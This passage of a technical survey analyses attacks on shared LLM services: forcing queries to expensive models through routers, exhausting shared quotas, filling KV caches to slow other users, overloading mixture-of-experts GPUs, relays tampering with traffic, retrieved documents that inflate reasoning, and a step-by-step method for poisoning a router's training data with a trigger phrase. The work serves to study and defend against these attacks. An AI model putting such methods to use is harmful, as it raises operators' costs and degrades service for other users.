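ordinary queries. Each added query also raises the number of strong calls that the router allows, which is why the factor is 1 − s instead of 1. With s = 50%, the attacker needs 1,000 queries a day to displace all 500 hard ones. With s = 5%, only 50 ordinary queries a day go to the strong model, and 53 forced queries displace them all. The routers that use the strong model most sparingly, and therefore save the most, are the easiest to monopolise.

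A middleman does more harm per query than an attacker who sends new queries, because altering existing queries doesn't increase the total, so the router makes no extra strong-model calls. Suppose the router sends 50% of 1,000 queries to the strong model. If a middleman puts triggers in 300 of the ordinary users' easy queries, those queries take 300 of the 500 strong-model calls, and 300 hard queries go to the weaker model instead.

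### Routers that follow a budget

Some newer routers adjust to spending instead of a share of queries. The one that Taberner-Miller (2026) describes in *ParetoBandit* has a target B for the average cost per query. After each query it updates a penalty λ:

new λ = λ + 0.05 × (c / B − 1),

where c is a running average of recent costs. The penalty can't go below zero or above five. When recent spending is above target, λ rises, and the router deducts more from the scores of expensive models. It also excludes any model whose price is above the highest price divided by 1 + λ. The most expensive model is therefore unavailable to everyone whenever λ is above zero.

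Under the router's published settings, one customer's query can limit which model later customers get. Taberner-Miller tested the router with Gemini-2.5-Pro at $0.015 per request, Mistral-Large at $0.00053 and Llama-3.1-8B at $0.00003. The highest of the three budget targets was $0.0019. If spending is exactly on target and λ is zero, a single Gemini call pushes λ above zero. If Mistral then answers every request, λ takes 17 requests to return to zero, and none of them can use Gemini. An attacker who could get a query to Gemini each time it became available would shut out many other users. But this router learns which model suits a query from how past answers were scored, and it is unknown whether a trigger could make it choose Gemini.

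Taberner-Miller found that the average cost per query never exceeded the target by more than about 4%, even when prices changed. But Taberner-Miller also notes that a sudden rise in traffic can push total spending over its limit even when the average cost is on target.

Other designs take later queries into account. The policy that Qin and colleagues propose weighs a model's chance of solving the current task against the later tasks that its cost might leave no budget for. At the tightest budgets in their tests, it solved more than twice as many mathematics and science problems as the best alternative. But the operator must know the total number of tasks in advance, and an attacker who adds queries makes that number wrong. The router in *SeqRoute* (2026), designed for conversations of several turns, learns to hold back the strong model when little of the budget remains. It ran out of budget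 7.5 percentage points less often than a router trained to imitate past choices. If a shared pool used such a router, honest users might start losing access to the strong model well before an attacker had emptied the pool.

No published test of a budget-following router appears to include users who try to exhaust the budget. The "adversary" in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) is a device in a mathematical proof, and it changes which model performs best from one batch of queries to the next.

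### What displaced users lose

The harm to a displaced user depends on how much worse the weak model is at that user's question. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 73% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Mixtral 8x7B 60%. On school mathematics the gap was much wider, at 58% against 14%. Applying those gaps to the examples above gives the number of correct answers lost per day:

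| Case | Ordinary queries displaced | Multiple-choice (13-point gap) | Mathematics (44-point gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota, evenly mixed | 125 | 16 | 55 |
| 50% share, attacker scores highest | 150 | 20 | 66 |
| Fixed quota, attacker first | 200 | 26 | 88 |

These estimates are rough because the gaps are averages over all the questions in each set, while the displaced queries are the ones the router classifies as hard. If the router classifies accurately, the weak model will do worse than average on these queries, but the strong model may too. In Elbakoury and colleagues' mathematics cascade, the strong model's accuracy was 97.88% overall but 94.12% on the problems the checker passed to it.

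Both models in the table are also old, and the loss in quality depends more on the choice of fallback model than on the gap between the best and worst models available. In Taberner-Miller's tests, a language model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 0.932, Mistral-Large 0.923 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.793. An answer from Mistral instead of Gemini therefore scores about 0.009 lower on average, while one from Llama scores 0.139 lower, about 15 times the loss. Mistral costs 18 times as much per request as Llama but less than a twentieth as much as Gemini. Falling back to a mid-priced model would prevent most of the loss in quality, at least on these questions.

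In a cascade, displaced users may get an answer that was already marked as doubtful. Elbakoury and colleagues report a load test in which 26 of 151 attempted model calls failed. When a cascade's last model failed, the cascade could still return an earlier answer that the checker had rejected. The same could happen when the strong model is over its quota, because the weak model's answer is ready and the software may return it instead of an error.

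### Why the harm is hard to see

An operator who monitors spending may see nothing wrong. Suppose that a strong call costs 2 cents and a weak one 0.1 cents. These are the daily figures for the example:

| Case | Total cost | Average per query | Ordinary queries displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | $10.50 | 1.05 cents | 0 |
| Attack, no quota | $16.50 | 1.27 cents | 0 |
| Attack, quota of 600 | $12.70 | 0.98 cents | 125 to 200 |
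| Attack, 50% share | $13.65 | 1.05 cents | 150 |

The average cost per query falls during the attack when the service uses a quota, because so many queries go to the weak model. With the adjustable threshold, the average stays exactly the same because total cost and the number of queries both rise by 30%, as they would if the service had become more popular. When a middleman alters existing queries, even the total cost stays the same at a 50% share.

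Other figures do change during an attack. Under a fixed quota, fallbacks to the weaker model begin to appear in the records, and if the threshold is adjustable, it rises. An operator who tracks either would notice the change, but a run of genuinely difficult questions has the same effect.

Average accuracy also understates the harm to the displaced queries. With 125 displaced queries and the 44-point gap, the accuracy of answers to ordinary users falls by 5.5 percentage points overall. The displaced queries all arrive after 6 p.m., and their expected accuracy drops from 58% to 14%. Elbakoury and colleagues make the same point about routing in general. In their extreme example, a cheap model is right 99% of the time, but all its errors fall on one critical type of medical question, which it always gets wrong.

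Users are unlikely to notice the switch, because they often don't know which model wrote an answer. Zhang and colleagues list this among the features that make routing attacks hard to detect. Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI replaced the small model that answers ChatGPT users who have reached their limit, a model users can't select. It also reports that heavy users had already noticed answers getting worse without warning once they passed the limit. Someone who has sent dozens of messages may guess the reason, but a user has no such clue if a stranger has used up the shared quota before the user's first question of the day.

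### The closest experiment

No published experiment appears to have traced this harm all the way from a trigger to another user's worse answer. Researchers have measured how often triggers work and how much the models differ in quality, but the displacement figures above are inferred by arithmetic. There is direct evidence for the step in between, in which one customer uses up shared capacity and the service sends another to the fallback model.

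That evidence comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*. They tested LiteLLM, an open-source gateway (software that passes an organisation's requests to model suppliers or to its own servers). Each team has its own key and limit on requests per minute, but the teams share "deployments", the individual model endpoints behind the gateway. When a deployment returns an error such as "too many requests", LiteLLM may stop using it for every team during a "cooldown", which lasts five seconds by default.

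In one test, each team could send 15 requests a minute, but the two main deployments could handle only six each. Team A sent 14 requests, and team B's request then went to a fallback deployment in another region. Team A could use up the shared capacity without exceeding its own limit because that limit was higher than the 12 requests a minute the two deployments could handle together.

LiteLLM can keep sending requests to the fallback after the main deployments have capacity again. In each of five further runs, team A sent 12 requests under the same limit of 15 a minute. Gao and colleagues waited until the main deployments had capacity again, and then team B sent 12 requests. LiteLLM sent 54 of team B's 60 requests to the fallback, although the main deployments could have answered them. In another test, with no limit on the attacker's key, bursts of requests that took up about 1.5% of the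 time caused LiteLLM to refuse 148 of the other team's 219 requests.

Gao and colleagues also found a flaw that let an attacker trigger the cooldown without using any of the deployments' capacity. After team A reached its own limit, two more requests were enough to push team B to the fallback, even though LiteLLM rejected both.

These experiments differ from a routing attack. The attacker sent ordinary requests and didn't need to fool a router. The limits applied per minute, so the shortages were brief. The fallback wasn't a weaker model, and Gao and colleagues didn't measure whether its answers were worse. They did measure the effect of refusing requests altogether, in a test where five participants voted on multiple-choice questions. The attacker controlled one vote and blocked the other four. The attacker's choice replaced the group's in all eight cases where the group had previously preferred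 another answer, and five correct decisions became wrong.

A fallback model can also run out of capacity. In an experiment in *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), the main supplier failed and 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup with a limit such as 15 requests a minute. The backup refused most of them. The software retried all the refused requests after the same fixed delay, which overloaded the backup again, and the cycle repeated. If an attacker uses up a shared quota at a busy time, the weak model could receive a similar surge, and some users might get no answer.

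Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a service may also have to fall back to a more expensive model when a cheap one reaches its rate limit, whatever the router recommends. An attacker could then raise the operator's bill by flooding the cheap model with easy queries, without adding a trigger to them.

### Which services share a quota

The full harm requires a limit that users share and an automatic fallback to a weaker model. The large chat and coding products mostly have one or the other:

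| Service | Who shares the limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus and Go, mid-2026 | Nobody: 160 GPT-5.5 messages per user every three hours | A smaller model answers until the reset |
| ChatGPT Business, late 2026 | Nobody at first; then the workspace shares any credits it has bought | Use continues on credits, or the user waits or picks another option |
| GitHub Copilot, before June 2026 | Nobody: a monthly number of premium requests per user | Cheaper included models for the rest of the month |
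| GitHub Copilot Business, since June 2026 | The whole organisation | The organisation pays for more, or GitHub blocks further use |
| LiteLLM | Teams have their own limits but share deployments | A fallback chosen by the operator, or an error |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Under that rule, one user's heavy use doesn't reduce another's allowance. OpenAI has since moved away from automatic fallback in parts of ChatGPT. Free accounts now have unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Plus and Pro users no longer switch to a smaller voice model when they reach their voice limit, according to OpenAI's release notes for September 9, 2026.

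A company can have both individual and shared limits. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes monthly limits on how much each individual can use, alongside an overage limit for the whole workspace. For ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes an allowance for each seat and optional credits for use beyond it. An attacker with one seat could use up the credits, but colleagues would still have their own allowances.

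A quota described as "shared" may be shared between models rather than between users. OpenAI warns in its guidance on GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex that switching models doesn't restore the allowance in a "shared usage pool". Similarly, a Business Standard seat has 15 Pro messages a month, which its user can divide between two models. Using up those messages affects only the person who holds the seat.

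Even an individual limit offers little protection against a middleman. In ChatGPT Business, automatic reasoning can use up a person's reasoning allowance while the fast Instant setting remains selected. A trigger that caused extra reasoning could therefore exhaust the victim's own allowance. (The rule for GPT-5.5 was safer in this respect: automatic switching to the Thinking model didn't count towards the limit on selecting it manually.)

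GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has moved from individual limits with a fallback to a shared pool without one. Under the old rule, which still applies to some annual individual plans, users who run out of premium requests can continue with included models, according to GitHub's guide to Copilot requests. Under the new rule, each Copilot Business user adds 1,900 credits a month, worth $19, to a pool for the whole organisation, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*. 365 Community's *GitHub Copilot's AI Credits Pool* says that the pool is first come, first served, and that a colleague's heavy use didn't affect anyone else before the change.

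When the pool is empty, the organisation either pays for further use or loses the features that use credits until the next billing cycle. GitHub doesn't switch users to a cheaper model, so the harm is easier to see, but it can last much longer than it would under a daily limit. If one account emptied the pool on the tenth of the month and the organisation didn't allow extra spending, other users would lose those features for about three weeks. An administrator can prevent this by giving each user a budget.

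Applications that other companies build on a gateway are more likely to have both a shared quota and a weaker fallback. The operator usually has one account with the model supplier, and all the application's users share that account's limit. Gateway software makes it easy to add a cheaper model as the fallback. It is not known how many operators use this setup.

### When heavy use leads to lower limits for everyone

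Giving each user a separate limit doesn't fully protect them from the effects of other people's use, because the provider can change the limits. Under GPT-5.5, the limits on free ChatGPT accounts could vary with "system conditions" and "abuse-prevention guardrails" as well as with a person's own use. If many accounts overloaded the system, other free users could reach their limits sooner.

GitHub tightened its limits in spring 2026. *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing* (2026), its announcement, explained that a user could pay the same amount for a quick question as for a coding session of several hours. Customers had increasingly been running long autonomous sessions, and GitHub had absorbed much of the cost. It made temporary changes to all its individual plans, including the free and student ones, and stopped selling new Copilot Business subscriptions through self-service.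 GitHub said these measures were meant to protect reliability and performance, and promised to loosen the usage limits once it billed customers by usage.

The customers in that case were using the product as intended, and GitHub didn't mention an attack. Still, people who had never run a long session faced tighter limits because other customers had run them. An attacker who made many queries expensive could put the same pressure on a flat-rate service, although the attack would have to be very large to affect a provider of GitHub's size.

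Resale could increase demand in a similar way, because one subscription then serves many people. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT forbid customers from sharing accounts, reselling access or using ChatGPT to power other services. OpenAI's guardrails can temporarily restrict an account that appears to break the rules, which limits the effect on other users if the right account is restricted.

Providers sometimes respond to heavy use by loosening limits. Android Authority (2026) reported that OpenAI temporarily removed a five-hour usage limit for some paid plans, including Plus and Business, when demand for GPT-5.6 exceeded expectations in July 2026. The article contrasted this with Google's decision to restrict use. OpenAI had recently made the model more efficient, which gave users about 10% more usage. An operator that buys strong-model calls from a supplier on a fixed budget is less able to loosen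 its limits.

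## How other users are slowed when the strong model runs on shared hardware

When an operator runs the strong model on its own machines, the main effect of rerouted queries is that other users wait longer. The delay depends on how the server divides its hardware among requests and how much of that hardware was free before the attack.

### How one server handles many requests

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time. The wait for the first token is any time spent in a queue plus the prefill time.

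To write each token, the model needs intermediate results for every earlier token in the prompt and the answer. The server keeps these results in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the serving program vLLM, gives figures for a model with 13 billion parameters. Each token takes up 800 kilobytes, so a request of 2,048 tokens needs 1.6 gigabytes. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes, the model's weights leave about 12 gigabytes for the KV cache, which is enough for only seven such requests at once.

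Servers process requests in batches because the requests in a batch can share one reading of the model's weights from memory. If a server must finish every answer in a batch before starting the next, one long answer delays all the other users. Under continuous batching, the server updates the batch at every step, usually one token per answer, replacing finished answers with waiting requests.

Longer answers use disproportionately more memory, because a request's share of the KV cache grows with every token and stays occupied until the answer ends. With a 600-token prompt, an answer of n tokens uses roughly

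600 × n + n² / 2

token-steps, where one token-step is the memory for one token during one step. That comes to 320,000 for an answer of 400 tokens and 3.2 million for one of 2,000. An answer five times as long therefore uses ten times as much memory over its lifetime.

### Why long answers alone may barely delay others

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested the effect of long answers on other users of a shared vLLM server. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on one L40S GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory and a batch size of 16. Between 50% and 75% of the requests came from an attacker using LoopLLM, an existing method for making models write long answers. Ordinary users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%.

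They attribute this to continuous batching:

1. A hostile request takes one of the 16 places in the batch and keeps it for a long time.
2. Short answers in the other places keep finishing, so those places keep becoming free.
3. A new request takes the next free place without waiting for the long answer to end.

Wang and colleagues also calculate that one hostile request delays another user's first token by at most T / B on average, where T is the time the server needs to read the hostile prompt and B is the number of places. If T is 100 milliseconds and there are 16 places, the limit is about 6 milliseconds, however long the hostile answer is.

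The derivation assumes that the server has spare memory and free places. If long answers filled all 16 places, a short request would have to wait for one of those answers to finish.

Later tokens also took about 5 milliseconds (7%) longer each. At each step the GPU has to read the KV cache of every request in the batch, so a long answer slightly slows all the others.

### When the delay spreads

The delay becomes serious when the KV cache fills up. On a vLLM server with default settings, this happens as follows:

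1. Running answers grow until almost no memory is free.
2. The request at the head of the queue needs more memory than is left. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so it stops there, even if a shorter request further back would fit.
3. The running answers keep growing. When one needs memory and none is left, vLLM evicts the most recently admitted request and puts it at the front of the queue.
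4. Once there is room, vLLM readmits the evicted request and rebuilds its KV cache, which takes processing time and fills the memory again.

vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide confirms that recomputing the lost results is the default. A server can instead copy them to another store and back. *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes a system that estimates both costs and chooses between them.

Wang and colleagues' attack, called Fill and Squeeze, forces a server into this cycle. The attacker sends requests that produce long answers until the memory is nearly full, then uses smaller requests to keep it at the limit. The attacker can estimate how full the memory is from the pauses between tokens in the answers they receive, even though they can't see the memory itself.

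The table gives averages for ordinary users over five runs, with attack prompts in plain English:

| Model | First token, before → during | Factor | Later tokens, before → during | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s → 11.05 s | 75 | 35 ms → 194 ms | 5.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s → 97.83 s | 742 | 68 ms → 244 ms | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s → 5.31 s | 68 | 38 ms → 90 ms | 2.4 |

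Wang and colleagues summarise the wait for the first token as 75 to 742 times the normal wait, but this range leaves out the third model. Later tokens took 2.1 to 7.3 times as long as on an undisturbed server, across two kinds of traffic. Wang and colleagues also report that later tokens took 1.5 to 4 times as long under their attack as under earlier attacks.

The averages don't show how much waits differed between users. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more for a first token, which accounts for at least 4 seconds of the 11-second average.

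The same experiments show that long answers can do a lot of harm without Fill and Squeeze's careful timing, as long as they fill the memory. An earlier attack called ExtendAttack caused 773 evictions on the DeepSeek model and raised the average wait for a first token to 13.3 seconds, a longer wait than Fill and Squeeze caused with plain-English prompts. Another earlier attack, Engorgio, sent 4,613 requests to Qwen3-8B without causing any evictions or making ordinary users wait longer for a first token. When Wang and colleagues skipped the filling stage and sent only small requests, 3,462 of them also caused no evictions and no first-token delay.

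Li and colleagues had earlier brought down a server with only ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so about 40 were soon running at once. After 80 prompts the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. It had four consumer GPUs and used Transformers, a general-purpose library, instead of a dedicated serving program. But a larger server, which ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators with 64 gigabytes each, also collapsed when its only defence was a filter for repetitive output.

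### Which server settings matter

Wang and colleagues used vLLM 0.11.2 with 90% of GPU memory available for the model and its KV cache. All users shared one pool of memory, with no limit per user. Several changes to this arrangement alter the result:

- **More GPUs.** Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the first-token delay. With eight, an attack of the same strength no longer worked.
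- **Shorter answers.** On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first token came no later than usual. Wang and colleagues credit the model's limit of 8,192 tokens and its habit of stopping early. Later tokens still took 1.7 times as long.
- **Skipping a blocked request.** A scheduler that let smaller requests overtake would remove most of the first-token delay, but not the slowdown in later tokens. Wang and colleagues argue this from the mechanism and didn't test it.
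- **Reserving memory in advance.** SGLang, another serving program, sets aside room for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so 16 requests can reserve space for 65,536 tokens they may never write. Ordinary long-answer attacks work better there. On Gemma3-12B, three earlier attacks produced average waits of 175 to 267 seconds, and Fill and Squeeze produced 212.

vLLM counts evictions, and an operator can monitor that count. If evictions are frequent, vLLM's guide recommends making more memory available or running fewer requests at once. A later section covers per-user limits and fair queues.

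Little is known about how close real services come to the danger point. Wang and colleagues observed, but didn't attack, a production service that ran two copies of a 235-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs each. Even in the busiest period, KV cache use stayed below 63%, so an attacker would have had to fill more than a third of the cache. In a separate test based on recorded traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times because ordinary users had already filled part of the cache.

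### What this implies for rerouted queries

Wang and colleagues' server ran a single model with no router, and nobody appears to have measured how a routing attack affects waiting times. But each rerouted query adds a request to the strong model's servers, so its effect should depend on how busy they already are.

In the earlier example of a middleman who forces one query in ten to the strong model, that model's share of queries rises from 20% to 28%. Its load is then 1.4 times the normal level if the rerouted queries need as much work as the others. Servers that normally run at 50% of capacity would run at 70%, and other users would probably notice little. Servers that normally run at 80% would receive 112% of the work they can handle, so the queue would grow for as long as the attack lasts. After an hour, a new request would wait about seven minutes.

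The same attack puts very different loads on the strong model depending on its normal share of queries:

| Normal strong share | Share under attack | Rise in strong-model load | Highest normal load at which servers keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 2.9-fold | about 34% |
| 20% | 28% | 1.4-fold | about 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1-fold | about 91% |
| 80% | 82% | 1.03-fold | about 98% |

An operator who rarely uses the strong model has probably bought little hardware for it, so a modest number of extra queries can overload that hardware. The weak model's servers become less busy at the same time, but that helps only if the operator can quickly switch them to the strong model.

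Easy queries often have short answers, which would make the real load lower than in the table. An attacker who also lengthens the answers removes that reduction. By the earlier calculation, an answer of 2,000 tokens uses ten times as much memory as one of 400.

A new prompt can also slow other users after the server has answered it. Many servers keep the KV cache of common openings, such as an application's standing instructions, so that later requests can skip part of the prefill. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, had one customer keep sending unfamiliar prompts, which pushed another customer's saved openings out of memory. In their largest test, only 4.92% of the victim's reusable blocks were still in memory, compared with 84.87% when the server counted the memory each customer filled against that customer.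 The difference was only about nine percentage points in their main comparison.

### Competition inside mixture-of-experts models

Some strong models also have a weak point in their design. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several networks, called experts, and a small gate picks a few of them for each token. The gate is often called a router too, but it chooses between parts of one model. Tokens from different users in the same batch may need the same expert.

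Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) that this competition can change another user's answer. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert processes per batch, and any tokens over the limit skip that expert. In their test, the attacker controlled seven of the eight prompts in a batch and filled one expert with tokens. The model's most likely answer to the eighth prompt, a request for 1 + 1, changed from 2 to 1.

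The test was deliberately artificial. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, has no such limit by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one. They also placed the victim last in the batch, and the correct answer had led the wrong one by only about six percentage points. Shuffling the batch or raising the limit stopped the attack. Another 2024 paper, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, shows how an attacker can use the same competition to work out what another user wrote.

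Later work has concentrated on speed. Large models often spread their experts over several GPUs, and at each layer every GPU must wait for the busiest one. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt made of one repeated token makes the gate repeatedly choose the same few experts. The GPUs that hold those experts become overloaded while the others sit idle, which delays every request in the batch.

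If each token uses k experts, and M GPUs hold E experts each, the busiest GPU can have at most

min(k, E) / (k / M)

times its fair share of the work. For Mixtral-8x7B on eight GPUs, k is 2 and E is 1, so the limit is four. The measured delay was smaller because the experts do only part of the model's work. Across 13 models, time to first token on eight GPUs rose by 20% to 148% when every request was hostile, and by 7% to 65% when half were.

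Adding GPUs made this attack worse, although it had defeated Fill and Squeeze. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rise was 22% with the experts spread over eight GPUs and 115% with 32. The two results come from different ways of dividing a model. Wang and colleagues split the model's calculations across all the GPUs, which left more memory for the KV cache. Spreading experts out leaves fewer on each GPU, so a heavily used expert can delay more GPUs.

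Huang and colleagues also sent such prompts to commercial services and, even by a cautious estimate, waited 1.5 to 4.7 times as long as for normal prompts. These figures measure the attacker's wait, and other users' delays may have been different. Expert overload may not fully explain the delays, because the largest ratio came from a Kimi model whose wait in the team's laboratory never exceeded 1.63 times the normal one.

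An attacker can also build the imbalance into the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, altered only the gates of open-weight models so that a secret trigger sends most tokens to experts on one GPU. The attack works only if the operator installs the altered model and places its experts where the attacker expects. On a four-GPU server running Mixtral, triggered requests gave that GPU an estimated 49 times as much expert work as a comparison GPU. The slowest first-token waits grew by only 43%, and the server completed 14% less work in the same time. A server that normally runs at 90% of capacity couldn't keep up after a loss of that size, so its queue would grow until the attack stopped.

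## Attacks carried in other people's queries or in the router's training data

Per-account limits cap the cost an attacker can add from their own account. If each account is allowed 50 strong-model calls a day at 2.08 cents each, an attacker with one account can add at most $1.04 to the daily bill. An attacker who can alter the queries of 1,000 other users can add up to $1,040 while every account stays within its limit. If the operator blocks the accounts with the highest costs, it loses honest customers, and the attacker may not have an account to block.

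### Intermediaries between the user and the model

Many developers reach language models through a relay, a service that accepts requests for several suppliers at one address. Researchers also call relays "API routers", but a relay doesn't necessarily choose between models. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a relay usually checks the customer's key, picks one of its own accounts with the supplier, forwards the request under that account, returns the answer and records the tokens used. The relay can read the query because the customer's encrypted connection ends there and the relay opens a new one to the supplier. New API, a popular program for running a relay, has about 1.25 million downloads, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

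A relay could therefore add a trigger to every query it handles. Zhang and colleagues assume such a relay, but they put the triggers into benchmark questions themselves and didn't test how easily someone could intercept real queries.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often relays tamper with traffic. The study tested 28 paid relays, bought through Taobao and other online shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into tool calls, which are a model's instructions to run commands or install software on the user's machine. The study found no cost triggers, and the tampering it found was in the model's answers, whereas a trigger has to be added to the query. Relays can alter queries too, but the 2% isn't an estimate of how many would do so to run up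 costs.

Even for malicious code, the 2% figure may be too low or too high, depending on the relay. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one relay changed instructions only after 50 earlier requests, and another only when the user's software ran commands without asking for approval, so a short test would miss both. But *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses from relays with English-language sites that accept credit cards or PayPal.

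A trigger is useful to a relay only if a cost-saving router sits further along the path, because a relay that picks the model itself can just pick the expensive one. Requests often pass through several relays, as Help Net Security reports, and the customer usually sees only the first, so one relay could aim a trigger at a router run by another. Malicious software inside the operator's own system could also add triggers. In March 2026 attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, the gateway described earlier. They were after passwords and keys, but the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems.

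If a relay added triggers, the extra cost would fall on whoever pays for the model calls beyond the relay. This is the operator, unless the operator passes on the charges. Relays that tamper with traffic are in real use, but triggers that raise costs have been added in transit only in the laboratory.

There is better evidence that relays charge innocent people's queries to someone else's account. Liu, Shou and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on forums and chat groups where people share access, and others used it to generate 100 million tokens. The team also set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other services began sending traffic through them, about two billion tokens in total. The people who wrote those queries may well have believed they were using an ordinary paid service. In a real case, the key's owner would pay, and blocking the people who wrote the queries wouldn't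 stop the relay from using the key for others.

### Web pages and documents that make a model overthink

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and add them to the prompt before answering. An attacker who can publish a web page or edit a shared document can therefore get text into other users' prompts.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to write such documents. The attacker first asks the target service a question and notes its answer and the sources it cites. The small model then writes a document for that question, using one of three approaches: adding an unrelated puzzle that takes a lot of reasoning, contradicting the facts in the other sources, or doing whatever it judges will work. Each document earns the reward

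found × (stealth + 0.3) × (tokens with the document / normal tokens).

"Found" is 1 if the service retrieves the document and 0 otherwise. "Stealth" is half a point for a correct answer plus half a point for an output with no visible sign of manipulation. Training on this reward favours documents that the service retrieves and that lengthen its output without anyone noticing.

The paper's summary reports up to 13.12 times as many tokens, a success rate above 90% and no harm to the answers, but no single result combines all three. The 13.12-fold increase came from attacking GPT-5 with contradictory documents, which the service retrieved for 85% of the questions. When the service retrieved them, the answer stayed correct about three quarters of the time, and only a quarter of the outputs hid the manipulation. A stealthier version of the attack raised GPT-5's output 7.55-fold. The contradictory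 documents only about doubled the output of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, got larger increases on questions that require both looking up facts and calculating. Their documents contain a contradiction that careful reasoning can't remove. For example, a document might assert that exactly two of three statements are true, while its own evidence supports only one. An automated search then rewrites the style of the passage to make the model reason for longer, leaving the contradiction in place. The table gives averages for 200 questions, with one planted document per question:

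| Model | Reasoning tokens, before → after | Factor | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 | 21 | 50% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 | 6.9 | 57% → 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 | 25 | 54% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 | 10 | 50% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 | 7.5 | 72% → 81% |

Accuracy rose on every model, perhaps because each planted passage is about the same facts as the question. Users would have no reason to complain about the answers, but they might notice that responses take longer.

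These attacks can make a weak model cost more than a strong one by causing it to generate many more tokens, so routing a query to the weak model doesn't always protect the operator. With the prices from an earlier example, Qwen-Plus's extra 53,000 tokens would cost about 13 cents at the weak model's $2.50 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.1's extra 2,900 tokens would cost about 7 cents at the strong model's $25.

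Software that reads material from many sources is vulnerable in the same way. *OverThink* (2025) reports that puzzles hidden in text the model had to read increased its reasoning up to 46-fold on one set of reading questions and up to 12.7-fold in coding agents.

The attacker's main difficulty is getting the service to retrieve the document. In both retrieval studies, the attacker wrote each document for a known question. When Liu, Ning and colleagues tried general-purpose documents, the service retrieved them for at most 3% of the questions in two of the three question sets, and for 14% to 42% in the third. An attacker would gain most by targeting a question that many people ask. If one query in 100 retrieves a document that makes it 13 times as expensive, the operator's total bill rises by 12%.

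Neither retrieval study included a router, so it's unknown whether such documents would also move queries to the strong model. If the router scores the user's question before the service adds the documents, they can't affect its choice, but if it scores the whole prompt, a document could contain a trigger as well as a puzzle. A cascade may be at risk in either case, because contradictory sources could make the weak model less confident in its answer.

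As with other long answers, whether the operator or the user pays depends on how the service charges. All the evidence comes from laboratories, where both teams placed their documents in test collections, not on the public web.

### Poisoned ratings in the router's training data

Routers often learn from public ratings. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. The RouteLLM routers learned from such votes. Anyone can take part, so an attacker can contribute training data without access to the operator's systems.

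*Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (2025) tests how an attacker could use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the router pick the strong model whenever a query contains a chosen phrase:

1. Select the questions on which the strong model has the smallest advantage, which are mostly easy ones.
2. Put a nonsense phrase of three words in front of each, and record the strong model as the winner.
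3. Add these examples to the training data and leave the original questions in place.
4. Train the router as usual.

The router sees the same easy questions with and without the phrase, and the phrase is the only thing that separates the two outcomes. In the main experiment, the attacker altered 10% of the simple queries:

| Router | Triggered queries sent to the strong model | Drop in accuracy on ordinary queries |
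|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity, with a 25-token phrase | 1.3% | 0% |
| Matrix factorisation | 85.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.9% | 4.8% |

Accuracy here means how often the router picks the right model. An operator who tested the matrix-factorisation router on ordinary queries would see almost no change in accuracy. Choosing the easiest questions also helped the attacker: the success rate fell to 77.5% on the matrix-factorisation router and 92.2% on the Llama-3-8B router when the questions were chosen at random.

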